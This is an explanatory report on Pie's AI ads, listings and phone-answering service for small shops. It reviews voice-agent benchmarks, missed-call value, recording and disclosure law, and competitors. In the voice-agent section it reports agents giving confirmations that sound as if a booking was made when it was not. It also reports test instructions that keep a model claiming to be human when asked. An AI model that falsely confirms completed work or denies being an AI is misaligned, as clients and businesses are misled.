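The single owner would do better to count first-time clients. Suppose she normally gets 30 a month and the ads bring in another 20. She would then expect about 100 new clients over two months with ads and 60 over two months without. If the counts varied only by chance, the standard error of the difference would be about 13, so a gap of 40 would be fairly convincing. Real demand varies more than chance alone would predict, so she should alternate months with and without ads and avoid the holiday rush.

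Google's own tool for this, Conversion Lift, measures the additional calls, purchases or visits that ads produce. Search Engine Land's *Google makes incrementality testing easier, cheaper, and faster* reported that Google had cut the minimum budget from about $100,000 to $5,000, which is still 11 months of advertising at $450 a month. According to Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*, a test also requires at least 1,000 recorded conversions, and advertisers using ordinary search campaigns have to go through a Google representative. Tests that meet these requirements can still be inconclusive. Google rates the feasibility of each planned test, and a "low" rating means at most a 30% chance of a conclusive result, according to PPC Land's *Google lowers incrementality testing threshold to $5,000 for advertisers*.

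The owner can do a rougher check for free with the Business Profile figures in Google Analytics. If Pie's dashboard credits the ads with 40 calls in a month, she can see whether total calls, bookings and direction requests rose by a similar amount. If they stayed flat, the ads may mostly have replaced free calls with paid ones. This check can't settle the question, because some people who click on an ad go to her profile and call from there, and Google doesn't report local pack ads separately from its other search ads. The figures are more useful if she turns the ads off for a month and sees whether calls fall.

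## AI phone answering in use

Pie's Front Desk is meant to answer a salon's phone when the staff can't. In recent tests with human callers, the best voice agents completed about 95% of simple tasks such as booking a dental check-up. Pie hasn't published a success rate for Front Desk, and there appears to be no public experiment on whether AI phone answering increases a small business's sales.

### One call, step by step

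A voice agent that answers the phone at a nail salon is probably one of two main types, which *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) calls cascade and speech-to-speech. In a cascade, one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in the caller's audio and produces spoken audio directly.

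Neither type has built-in access to a business's free appointments. The business has to give the model written instructions and tools, which are actions it can request from other software. *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a complete example for a dental clinic. The instructions contain the clinic's opening hours and rules, such as no double-booking. When a new patient asks for Tuesday at 9:30, the model looks up her registration, checks the calendar and sends a booking request with her name and the time. It then reads the appointment back to her. If the whole day is full, it offers her the waiting list.

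The clinic's model can also send a request to a supervisor and pass on the decision. Other agents transfer the caller. Restaurants that use Yelp's voice agent, Yelp Host, can send catering inquiries and supplier calls to different staff numbers. Our salon would want a person to handle a complaint about an injured nail, but nobody may be available at 8 p.m., so the agent also needs to take a message.

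Pie has disclosed very little about how Front Desk works beyond the basic functions it announced at launch. Lightspeed writes that Pie runs inside software the business already uses, but the launch coverage doesn't include the type of voice agent, the models behind it or how it hands a caller over to staff. The calendar connection is the most important thing for an owner to check, because an agent without access to the live calendar can only take booking requests. She can test this by phoning the agent to book an appointment and checking whether it appears in the calendar.

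### What goes wrong on a call

Delay is a common problem, especially for cascades. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, the three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool, long enough for a caller to ask if anyone is there or hang up. The cascades scored between 0.28 and 0.58 out of 1 for the timing of their replies, compared with 0.82 or 0.83 for the speech-to-speech models. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists two newer models that start talking in under a second, Google's Gemini 4 Live at 0.39 seconds and Grok Voice 3.0 at 0.81, though looking something up in a calendar can add to that.

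An agent also has to distinguish an interruption from a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a word to a child in the back seat. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on this. OpenAI's system ignored such sounds only 6% of the time. xAI's ignored them 57% of the time, but it cut callers off 84 times per 100 turns.

Accents and background noise hurt some systems much more than others. Bogavelli and colleagues gave the simulated callers a French accent, which reduced the cascades' task completion by 10 percentage points on average. Adding coffee-shop noise increased the loss to 19 points, while the speech-to-speech models lost no more than five on average. Speech-to-speech systems can still do badly with accents. In Ray and colleagues' retail tasks, a range of accents cut the xAI system's success rate from 48% to 30% but lowered Google's by only one point.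 Ray's team used synthetic voices, so real accents could give different results. Before relying on an agent, an owner could ask a few regular clients with different accents to make test calls.

Names, email addresses and confirmation codes are particularly hard because one wrong letter can make them useless. Ray and colleagues found that failing to identify the caller was the main bottleneck, and agents got names and emails wrong even when callers spelled them out. A salon has an easier job than an airline because it can usually manage with a first name and a phone number, and caller ID may supply the number.

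An agent can also give the wrong price or hours when it understands the caller perfectly. If the salon raised its gel manicure from $45 to $50 but nobody updated the agent's price list, the agent will quote $45. Models also sometimes depart from the information they're given, even when it's correct. In Bogavelli and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 made the right changes to the records in 74% of conversations. Only 47% of conversations passed all the accuracy checks, which also covered following the company's policies and saying names and amounts correctly.

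Pie already keeps its clients' listings up to date, so it could give Front Desk the same information about their hours and services. That would be an advantage over a separate answering service, but Pie hasn't confirmed that the products share this information.

### How often voice agents finish the task

Success rates in 2026 tests range from below 50% to nearly 100%, mostly because the tasks differ. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) used some of the hardest tasks. Most of its simulated callers had phoned a bank, insurer or similar institution after its self-service system turned them away, and the agent had to work out which rules applied. Artificial Analysis paid people to call about everyday errands.

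| Test | Callers | Tasks | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | AI | Retail, airline and telecom customer service | 51% on clear lines, 38% with noise, accents and interruptions |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | AI | Airline, human resources and IT support | 50% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | AI | Banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions | 49% |
| Artificial Analysis | People | Errands such as booking a dentist or ordering takeout | 95% |

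These figures all measure task success, not sales. GPT-Realtime-1.5's success rate varied widely by task. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, it completed 88% of the errands with human callers but only 39% of the tasks in the current version of τ-Voice. Booking a manicure is much more like booking a dentist appointment than disputing an insurance claim, so the 95% figure is the better guide to what a good agent could do for a salon.

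Newer models also do much better on the hard tasks. Phonic 1.1 leads the current version of τ-Voice with 83%, and Gemini 4 Live scores 75%. The low scores from the spring no longer reflect the best models, but a vendor may still use an older or cheaper one.

If 60 people a month try to book with the salon's agent, a 95% success rate means three failed bookings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting succeeded 74% of the time, which would mean about 16. Yet human callers liked talking to that model more than any other on the leaderboard. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) notes that some calls sound as though the booking went through when it didn't, so an owner who picks an agent by listening to a few pleasant recordings could easily choose a poor one.

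The worst outcome is a client arriving for an appointment that was never booked. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation*, a guide for developers, recommends checking the result of a request in the booking software, because a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove that the appointment was saved. Having the software text clients only after it saves an appointment would also protect them.

Performance on real calls will probably be somewhat below the 95%, because Artificial Analysis excludes conversations in which the caller strayed too far from the assigned task, while a salon has to handle clients who change their minds. One successful test call is also weak evidence that a system is reliable. When Bogavelli and colleagues ran each task five times, even the most consistent system had only about a 28% chance of passing the accuracy checks all five times.

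There is less evidence about agents already working for businesses. Cekura's *Voice AI benchmark experiments* (2026) reports 270 test calls to nine live agents from different vendors. Cekura, which sells testing for voice agents, compared them on qualities such as tone, speed and recovery from interruptions. The scores don't show how many customers booked, and Front Desk wasn't among the nine.

### Yelp Host's first million calls

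Yelp launched Yelp Host in October 2025 and says it has since handled more than 1 million restaurant calls. Call volume grew by an average of 38% a month through June 2026. If growth was steady at that rate, a total of 1 million calls would mean about 22,000 in the first month and 290,000 in June. That is substantial use, but PPC Land's *Yelp Host adds OpenTable* notes that growth from a small base can slow quickly.

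These figures include every call, whether the caller booked a table, asked about parking or gave up. Yelp now shows each restaurant how many of its calls lead to reservations, so it presumably has the data to publish an overall rate.

Yelp says the million calls add up to nearly two years of conversation, or about a minute each. In the same announcement, Alyssa Gangeri, a partner in the restaurant The Butter Milk Ranch, said Yelp Host saves her team 80 hours a week, which seems high. At a minute a call, that would be 4,800 calls a week, or nearly 700 a day. According to a sponsored article in Restaurant Dive, the restaurant has 600 to 700 guests a day, not counting the front counter, so it would be getting roughly one call per guest. Her calls may be longer than average, or she may be counting the time staff lose when the phone interrupts them. Either way, other restaurants are unlikely to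 save 80 hours a week, the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

Yelp also agreed in January 2026 to buy Hatch for about $270 million in cash, PPC Land reported. Hatch automates replies to people who have asked a service business, such as a home repair firm, for a quote. The price reflects the business Yelp expects from automated follow-up, but it isn't evidence that a plumber who uses Hatch wins more jobs.

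### Experiments with AI and human voices

The largest randomized experiment on voice agents comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied 70,000 job applicants whom a recruitment firm randomly assigned to an AI or human interviewer. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

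The AI interviews were more consistent and collected more useful information, which is encouraging for a salon that wants every caller's name, service and preferred time. But about 7% of the interviews had technical problems, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. A salon's caller has less reason than a job applicant to stay on the line after a glitch, and might phone another salon instead.

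AI did worse at collecting debts. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the humans had. Humans then took over the AI's cases and nearly closed the gap, but a small difference remained a year later. The AI dates from around 2021, well before today's voice models, and it had to push people to do something they didn't want to do, whereas someone calling to book a manicure needs much less persuading.

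The closest evidence on sales from incoming calls is Centerfield's *How Agentic AI Expands Access, Coverage, and Conversion*. Centerfield, a marketing company, compared AI and human agents on 72,767 calls about car insurance in May and June 2026. It reports that the two had similar sales rates and that AI cut the cost per call by about 83%. The AI asked the opening questions and passed suitable callers on, so this doesn't show that it can close a sale by itself. Centerfield also doesn't publish the sales rates or say that it assigned callers at random. If the AI got easier calls, it could have performed worse than the human agents despite similar sales rates.

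All three studies compared AI with a person who was available to talk. At 8 p.m., the salon's alternative is voicemail, which is much easier to improve on. Front Desk could be clearly worse than a good receptionist and still bring in bookings the salon would otherwise lose.

### What a missed call is worth

Reliable figures on how many calls small businesses miss are hard to find. Vendors often claim that 62% go unanswered. The usual source is a study by the marketing company 411 Locals, which followed only 85 businesses and counted calls that went to voicemail as unanswered, so it is a weak basis for estimating how many calls a nail salon misses in 2026. The owner can get a much better number from her own phone records, ideally separating calls during opening hours from those at night.

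Her monthly gain from answering the missed calls is:

Value = missed calls × share from new customers × share who book × margin per booking

A hypothetical salon gets 300 calls a month and misses 60. If 30% of the missed calls come from new customers, 40% of those customers book and each booking earns $25 after wages and supplies, answering the missed calls would add $180 a month. These numbers are invented, although the 40% is close to the 42% of phone leads who buy or book during the call in Invoca's data. The table changes one input at a time.

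| Input | Starting value | Range | Monthly gain across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed calls | 60 | 20 to 120 | $60 to $360 |
| Share from new customers | 30% | 20% to 50% | $120 to $300 |
| Share who book | 40% | 25% to 55% | $113 to $248 |
| Margin per booking | $25 | $15 to $94 | $108 to $677 |

Doubling any input doubles the result. The margin matters most here because it has the widest range, mainly depending on whether the owner counts repeat visits. The $94 figure is based on a quarter of new clients coming back every month for the rest of the year. If a repair shop earns $240 on a typical job, 20 missed calls are worth about $576 a month at the same rates, over three times as much as the salon's 60.

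Yelp Host is for restaurants, but its starting price of $249 a month is a useful comparison. At that price, the salon would need to be missing about 83 calls a month to break even on first visits alone, or 22 if repeat visits are counted.

The formula also assumes that all these customers would otherwise be lost. Some would leave a message, book online or try again in the morning. If half of them would have come anyway, the $180 falls to $90 and both break-even numbers double. A salon that is full on Saturdays gains nothing from another Saturday request unless the caller accepts a different day. But the formula also leaves out existing clients who call to reschedule, and answering them may prevent some no-shows.

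### When the caller is an AI

Some calls a salon answers will come from the Google feature that phones local businesses for searchers. The searcher fills in a form, and Google emails her the answers, usually in about half an hour. Google doesn't book anything, so she still has to contact the business she chooses.

Such a call interrupts a manicurist who is with a client, and it may not lead to a booking. A voice agent can take it instead. Grok Voice 3.0 costs $4.80 per hour of audio, so a three-minute call costs about 24 cents in model fees. But accurate prices matter even more on these calls, because a wrong quote could go straight into an email next to other salons' prices.

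The agent also has to handle a caller that won't book. If its instructions require it to offer an appointment and collect a phone number before ending the call, the two systems could keep repeating the same exchange. These calls will also make the salon's statistics harder to interpret. Ten calls from Google with no bookings would lower the agent's recorded conversion rate, even if two of the searchers later booked online.

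Most of the benchmarks have two AIs talk to each other on the phone, so there is plenty of experience with such calls. The conversations are usually coherent, but the AI caller can make mistakes. When Bogavelli and colleagues checked four systems, they had to rerun 12% of conversations, nearly always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions. A salon can't rerun a real call, so it should confirm any unusual request with the customer.

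Other AI agents may call for more than a quote. Pine sells consumers an agent that phones companies to negotiate bills, request refunds and cancel subscriptions. Pine claims a 93% success rate in negotiations. A salon that sells memberships or prepaid packages should decide in advance which refunds its own agent may grant. Requiring the owner's approval for every refund is probably safest.

### Recording, disclosure and sales claims

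Recording calls is a legal risk for businesses with callers in California, where the law generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a woman who phoned Domino's to order a pizza sued the company whose AI handled the call, alleging that it had intercepted and recorded the call without her consent. ConverseNow argued that it was only acting for Domino's. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed her wiretapping claims to proceed, partly because ConverseNow could allegedly use the calls to improve its own products.

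The judge didn't decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law, but the reasoning matters to any voice-agent vendor that learns from its clients' calls. California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so 300 unlawful recordings in a month could in theory cost $1.5 million. Telling callers at the start that an AI is answering and that an outside company is recording would reduce the risk.

Google Ads has begun using AI to judge whether calls from ads are real leads. PPC Land reports that call recording is on by default for most users, so an owner may be recording calls without having thought about it. A salon that uses both Google Ads and a voice agent should check the settings of each.

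Rules on telling callers that they are speaking to an AI vary by state. California's 2019 bot law bans using a bot to mislead people in order to make a sale, but it was written for websites and apps and may not cover phone calls. Utah requires businesses to disclose the use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. In its published dental clinic instructions, Artificial Analysis tells the model to stay in character even if the caller asks whether it is an AI. That is fine in a test with paid participants, but it would conflict with Utah's rule if a business there did the same.

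A business may lose some sales if its AI tells callers that it is AI. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI callers offering loan renewals did as well as skilled humans, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI. The effect is probably much smaller when someone calls a salon to make an appointment and might otherwise have reached voicemail.

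Stricter rules apply when the AI places calls than when it answers them. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under federal robocall law, which generally requires consent before calling. A firm could therefore need consent before having an AI agent call former clients to fill empty appointments.

The law also limits what vendors can promise small businesses. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI and related business opportunities, alleging that it had misled buyers about their likely earnings and its refund guarantees. The agency said some small businesses had lost as much as $250,000. Both this case and *Taylor* may have changed since 2025, so anyone relying on them should check the court records. An owner considering a voice agent should get the refund terms in writing and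 ask how the vendor calculated the extra sales it promises.

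## Prices, sales channels and competition

Pie costs much less than a marketing agency, but so do several of its competitors. Some software companies now sell their own AI receptionists to the shops Pie wants to reach, and OpenAI lets businesses manage their details in ChatGPT for free.

### Pie's price and agency fees

Pie says agencies can charge a local business $2,500 to $5,000 a month, often on a long contract. It doesn't publish its own regular price, so the best guide is the $359 a month that The Next Web reported for the nail salon in Los Angeles.

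It is unclear whether the $359 includes ads. If Pie's own fee is $99, as it is at MoeGo and Tekmetric, the remaining $260 would cover about $8.70 of ads a day, a plausible budget for one shop. If ads cost another $15 a day, the salon owner's total of $809 is still less than a third of the lowest agency fee Pie quotes.

Pie's range looks high for a shop this size. MoeGo tells groomers that an agency costs $500 to $1,500 a month, and because it sells a competing ads service, it has no reason to understate what agencies charge. Boulder SEO Marketing's *Google Business Profile only* lists a package at $1,000 a month, in which a person manages the shop's Google profile, directory listings and reviews. These prices all come from companies with something to sell, but they suggest a salon could hire an agency for one or two jobs at well under $2,500.

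Pie also has competitors in its price range. Otis sells advertising software, and Thryv's *Grow your business faster* offers small firms a broader marketing package.

| Service | Monthly fee | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| MoeGo Ads | $99 per location | Automated Google ads, profile updates, review replies and tracking of AI answers |
| Otis Essential | $100 plus a 12% service fee | Self-serve advertising software |
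| Otis Pro | $250 plus a 10% service fee | A marketing expert, for shops that spend at least $3,000 a month on ads |
| Thryv Signature | $399 | A website, social media management and help with listings |
| Boulder SEO Marketing | $1,000 | A person who manages the Google profile |

A groomer would pay $549 a month through MoeGo, including $450 of ads. With the same ad budget, Otis Essential would cost $604 if the 12% fee applies to ads. Otis Pro, which includes human help, costs far more, at $3,550 a month with the smallest ad budget.

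According to PPC Land, the agencies in Pie's price comparison typically buy the advertising, produce the ads, manage the account and write reports. Pie automates part of that work. A salon might still need someone to photograph its work, redo its website or find out why bookings have dropped.

The lower price matters most to owners who could never justify hiring an agency. If half of each sale is profit, a salon needs $718 in extra sales, or about 15 manicures at $50, to cover a $359 bill. It needs 100 extra manicures to cover a $2,500 agency fee.

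Google sells local ads directly to businesses, so many owners would otherwise do the work themselves. For them, the main benefit of paying a $99 monthly fee is the time it saves. If an owner values her time at $30 an hour, the fee is worth paying if it saves her more than about three hours a month.

The software may also buy ads more cheaply. Tekmetric says a click costs up to $1.00 through its service, compared with about $3.67 for a typical mobile search ad for auto repair. It attributes the difference to its focus on Google Maps, which it says advertisers can't easily control in standard Google Ads. At those prices, $450 buys at least 450 clicks instead of about 123. Tekmetric calls the figures "directional", and the cheaper clicks may lead to fewer repairs.

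### Selling through software that shops already use

Pie sells directly to owners, but Sheena reports that it relies on partnerships with software platforms to grow. When Pie announced its partnerships with Tekmetric and MoeGo, Tekmetric had more than 15,000 repair shops as customers and MoeGo had more than 10,000 pet-care businesses. An owner can come across the service in the program she uses for appointments, so Pie doesn't have to send a salesperson to every shop. PPC Land argues that these partnerships threaten small agencies more than competing agencies do.

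Far fewer than 25,000 businesses will subscribe. If one in ten of the 25,000 paid $99 a month, the fees would total about $3 million a year, and Pie would presumably have to share them with its partners. Pie will probably need many more partners, more direct customers or a higher price to satisfy investors who put in $19.5 million.

In June, Pie promised its software partners new subscription income, customers who stay longer and double-digit growth in transaction revenue. Vertical software companies often take a small share of the card payments they process, so they earn more when the shops using their software sell more.

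The subscription may matter more to these partners than card payments do. Suppose a software company keeps 0.5% of card payments and a third of the $99 fee (both shares are invented). If the ads bring a shop another $1,000 in monthly sales, the company earns $5 from the extra card payments and $33 from the subscription. It earns the $33 even if the ads bring in no customers. If the real shares are similar, a partner has more reason to sign shops up than to check whether the ads work.

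Double-digit growth in transaction revenue also seems unlikely across a partner's whole business. If one shop in ten subscribed and each grew by an extra 15%, total payments would rise by about 1.5%. Pie may mean growth at the shops that subscribe, or it may expect more shops to start using the partner's payment system.

Some of the new sales would also come at the expense of other shops that use Tekmetric. When a driver switches between two of these shops, Tekmetric processes a similar payment either way. Tekmetric tells shops that a nearby competitor can also use Digital Ads, and that the two shops' positions may rotate.

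The parent companies of Capital One Ventures, WEX Venture Capital and Amex Ventures could benefit in similar ways. More sales generally mean more card payments, and an owner who charges $450 of ads a month to a business card puts another $5,400 a year on it. Lenders also gain if higher sales help shops repay their debts. Tekmetric, for example, offers loans with Stripe Capital that shops repay as a percentage of daily transactions. The venture arms may also expect their shares in Pie to rise in value.

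Whether this channel can support Pie depends heavily on how long customers stay. At $99 a month, if 5% of customers cancel each month, the average customer stays 20 months and pays $1,980. If 10% cancel each month, the average customer stays 10 months and pays $990, and 28% of customers remain after a year. Owners may be less likely to cancel a service that is built into their appointment software.

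### When partners sell their own versions

On November 3, 2026, Tekmetric (2026) opened early access to Tekmetric Receptionist, which answers calls that a shop's staff can't get to. It books appointments on the shop's live schedule and greets returning customers by name. It queues more complicated calls for a person to return. Tekmetric plans a general release in early 2027.

Tekmetric's receptionist does much the same job as Pie's Front Desk. Tekmetric is selling it as its own product but didn't name a supplier, so Pie could be providing some of the technology. Other repair software companies have also launched their own AI receptionists. AutoLeap has one called AIR, according to Used Car News' *Tech Firm Launches Auto Shop AI Receptionist*. Fullbay has one for heavy-duty repair shops, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Fullbay introduces 'Claudia' AI receptionist for repair shops*.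 One shop in Fullbay's pilot reported more than $1,200 a week in repair orders from it.

Phone answering is an obvious product for these companies to build because they already have the shop's calendar and customer records, whereas Pie has to connect to another company's software. Advertising is probably safer for Pie, because running ads well takes experience with several ad platforms, and Pie can learn from salons, gyms and groomers as well as repair shops.

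A partner can also acquire or combine with a company that has what it needs. In October 2024, Tekmetric joined with Shopgenie, which made customer-management software for repair shops, to offer a single platform. Tekmetric's founder announced the deal in *Tekmetric and Shopgenie Join Forces to Revolutionize Auto Repair Shop Management* (Patel, 2024).

Pie would be fairly easy to replace. MoeGo and Tekmetric sell Pie's ad services under their own names, so many owners wouldn't notice if the supplier changed. Pie could protect itself with long contracts, but it hasn't disclosed the terms of its partnerships.

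Partners may also have other products they would rather sell first. Tekmetric advises shops to set up reminders and follow-ups for existing customers before paying for ads to attract new ones. In an Ipsos survey of 1,147 car owners, 38% said a shop had recommended work and never followed up. Tekmetric commissioned the survey and sells software for follow-ups, but the advice is sensible because a customer who already has an estimate for new brakes is much cheaper to win than a stranger.

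### What rival companies have raised

Pie's $19.5 million round was smaller than some others in AI search. Profound, which Sheena lists among the startups that help brands appear in AI responses, raised $96 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round that Lightspeed also led. Axios (2026) reported that Brandlight, which monitors how AI models describe companies, raised $30 million. Searchable, in the same market, raised less than Pie, at $14 million.

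Peec AI, which raised $21 million, sells marketing teams a tool to track their brands in AI answers and see which sources shape those answers. According to TechCrunch's *As consumers ditch Google for ChatGPT, Peec AI raises $21M*, Peec AI's valuation tripled to more than $100 million in the four months after its previous round, which is too short a time to learn whether most customers stay.

These companies mainly sell to brands that have marketing staff to use the data. A manicurist is unlikely to study which websites ChatGPT cites, so Pie has to make the changes for her.

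Pie's closer rivals sell to small firms. Fortune (2025) reported that Beside raised $32 million for an AI receptionist that works with a business's existing phone number. Beside was already handling millions of calls a month. Its round was larger than Pie's, although its service competes with only one of Pie's three products. LXA lists an $11.5 million round for Mega, which wants to compete with local marketing agencies.

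Lassie raised $35 million for AI that handles small businesses' routine work, starting with doctors' offices, according to Orrick's *Lassie Raises $35 Million in Series A Round Led By A16z* (2026). It doesn't compete with Pie for nail salons yet, but Pie's investors also want Pie to take on more of a shop's daily work.

These investments show that investors expect demand, but they are weak evidence that small-business owners benefit, because venture investors can accept many failures if a few companies grow very large. Lightspeed invested in both Profound and Pie, so those two investments reflect one firm's view of the market and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

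### Could ChatGPT and Google absorb Pie's services?

The Next Web asked whether getting businesses into ChatGPT is a lasting business or a feature that the big platforms will add themselves. OpenAI took a step towards adding it in November 2026, when it released a test version of Business Hub, where a business can claim its profile, correct its details and see how people engage with it in ChatGPT. Business Hub is free at launch, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles*. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

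Owners can therefore do part of Pie's AI Search work for ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI can also draw on what users actually do, which outside tracking services can only estimate by asking sample questions. This difference matters for MoeGo, which advertises "AI search optimization" in *Win every search near you on Google & AI* but describes the feature on its help page only as a way to track how a business appears.

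Business Hub doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will recommend a business. In *Businesses in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says only that the assistant "may use" the information a business supplies. Taing (2026) makes the same point in *ChatGPT Business Hub Gives SMBs More Control, But Claiming Doesn't Guarantee Visibility*, and adds that accurate listings elsewhere and a helpful website still help a business get found. Pie can offer to maintain the listings and website, though an owner with one shop and steady hours may need little upkeep.

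OpenAI has also introduced Business Agents, which answer customers' questions inside ChatGPT using information from the business. It is starting with eligible US online shops and online service businesses, so a nail salon probably can't use one yet. If OpenAI extends them to local appointments, some clients could book without phoning, and Front Desk would have fewer calls to answer.

Businesses can now buy ads in ChatGPT too. According to OpenAI's *Billing & Payment*, they can set up an account themselves and pay by credit card. This could help Pie if Growth managed ChatGPT ads alongside those on Google and Yelp. But the ads could hurt AI Search if they draw attention away from businesses ChatGPT recommends for free. Few calls come from ChatGPT so far, so a salon can reasonably wait to see how the ads perform for other businesses.

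Google offers free business profiles and sells ads on Search, Maps and Waze. In August 2026, it began moving Local Services Ads into Google Ads, so some owners should eventually have one fewer system to learn. Yelp sells ads and phone answering, and PPC Land cites reports that Apple is preparing ads for its Maps app.

A service that covers every advertising channel becomes more useful as the number of channels grows. Google has little reason to tell a salon to move $100 of its budget to Yelp, but Pie can do so if Yelp brings in customers more cheaply.

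One salon's ads won't produce enough data for that decision, though. If the salon splits $450 evenly among three platforms and pays $48 for each new customer, as one Tekmetric shop did, each platform brings in about three new customers a month. A platform could easily bring in five by chance. Pie would have to combine results from many similar salons, which gives it an advantage over an owner working alone.

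AI Search seems the most likely product to become a free feature, since the companies that own AI assistants can collect business details and report results directly. Managing ads across competing platforms has better prospects as a paid service. Front Desk may face its toughest competition from the companies that provide appointment-calendar software.

### Do AI tools bring in customers?

Eric Groves, chief executive of Alignable, a networking site for small business owners, argues in *Big Tech's AI race will save small business owners time* (2026) that the big AI companies' assistants save owners time but don't solve their main problem, finding customers. He cites a Bluehost survey of 350 US owners, in which 78% said AI saved them time every week but 43% had seen no change in revenue. Alignable's members say that about 85% of their customers come through referrals.

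Groves discloses that he has an interest in the argument because Alignable has its own assistant, Allie, which uses data on relationships between businesses. He believes this kind of AI will bring growth. He wasn't writing about Pie, but his argument applies to any company that promises owners more customers through AI.

The 85% figure probably overstates the importance of referrals for a typical shop, because people who join a networking site are likely to rely on them more than most. His examples include accountants who send clients to financial planners and realtors who work with home inspectors. A nail salon has fewer partners like that, but its clients recommend it to friends.

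Even if the 85% referral figure is right, advertising could still add clients. If a salon gets 30 new clients a month and 85% come through referrals, four or five come from elsewhere. Ads that brought in five more would roughly double that group and raise the total by a sixth. The Bluehost survey covers AI in general, and some AI tools, such as software that drafts emails, may save time without affecting sales. Pie buys ads, and in the randomized Yelp experiment, ads brought restaurants more calls.

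Lightspeed makes a similar case for Pie, arguing that owners want customers and have little interest in learning to buy keywords. It says small businesses spend about $640 billion a year trying to grow, which is nearly $1,500 a month for each of the more than 36 million small businesses it counts. Some very large budgets must raise that average, since plenty of small businesses have only one person, but it suggests that Pie can grow by replacing existing spending.

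Groves also warns that an assistant from an advertising company will tend to recommend more advertising. The risk is smaller with a flat fee, as at MoeGo and Tekmetric, because the company earns the same $99 whether a shop spends $7 or $30 a day, while Otis's percentage fee rises with the budget. But even a company with a flat fee has little reason to tell an owner to stop advertising and ask her regulars to bring a friend. If she gave both the regular and the friend $10 off, each new client would cost her $20, less than half what the Tekmetric shop paid.
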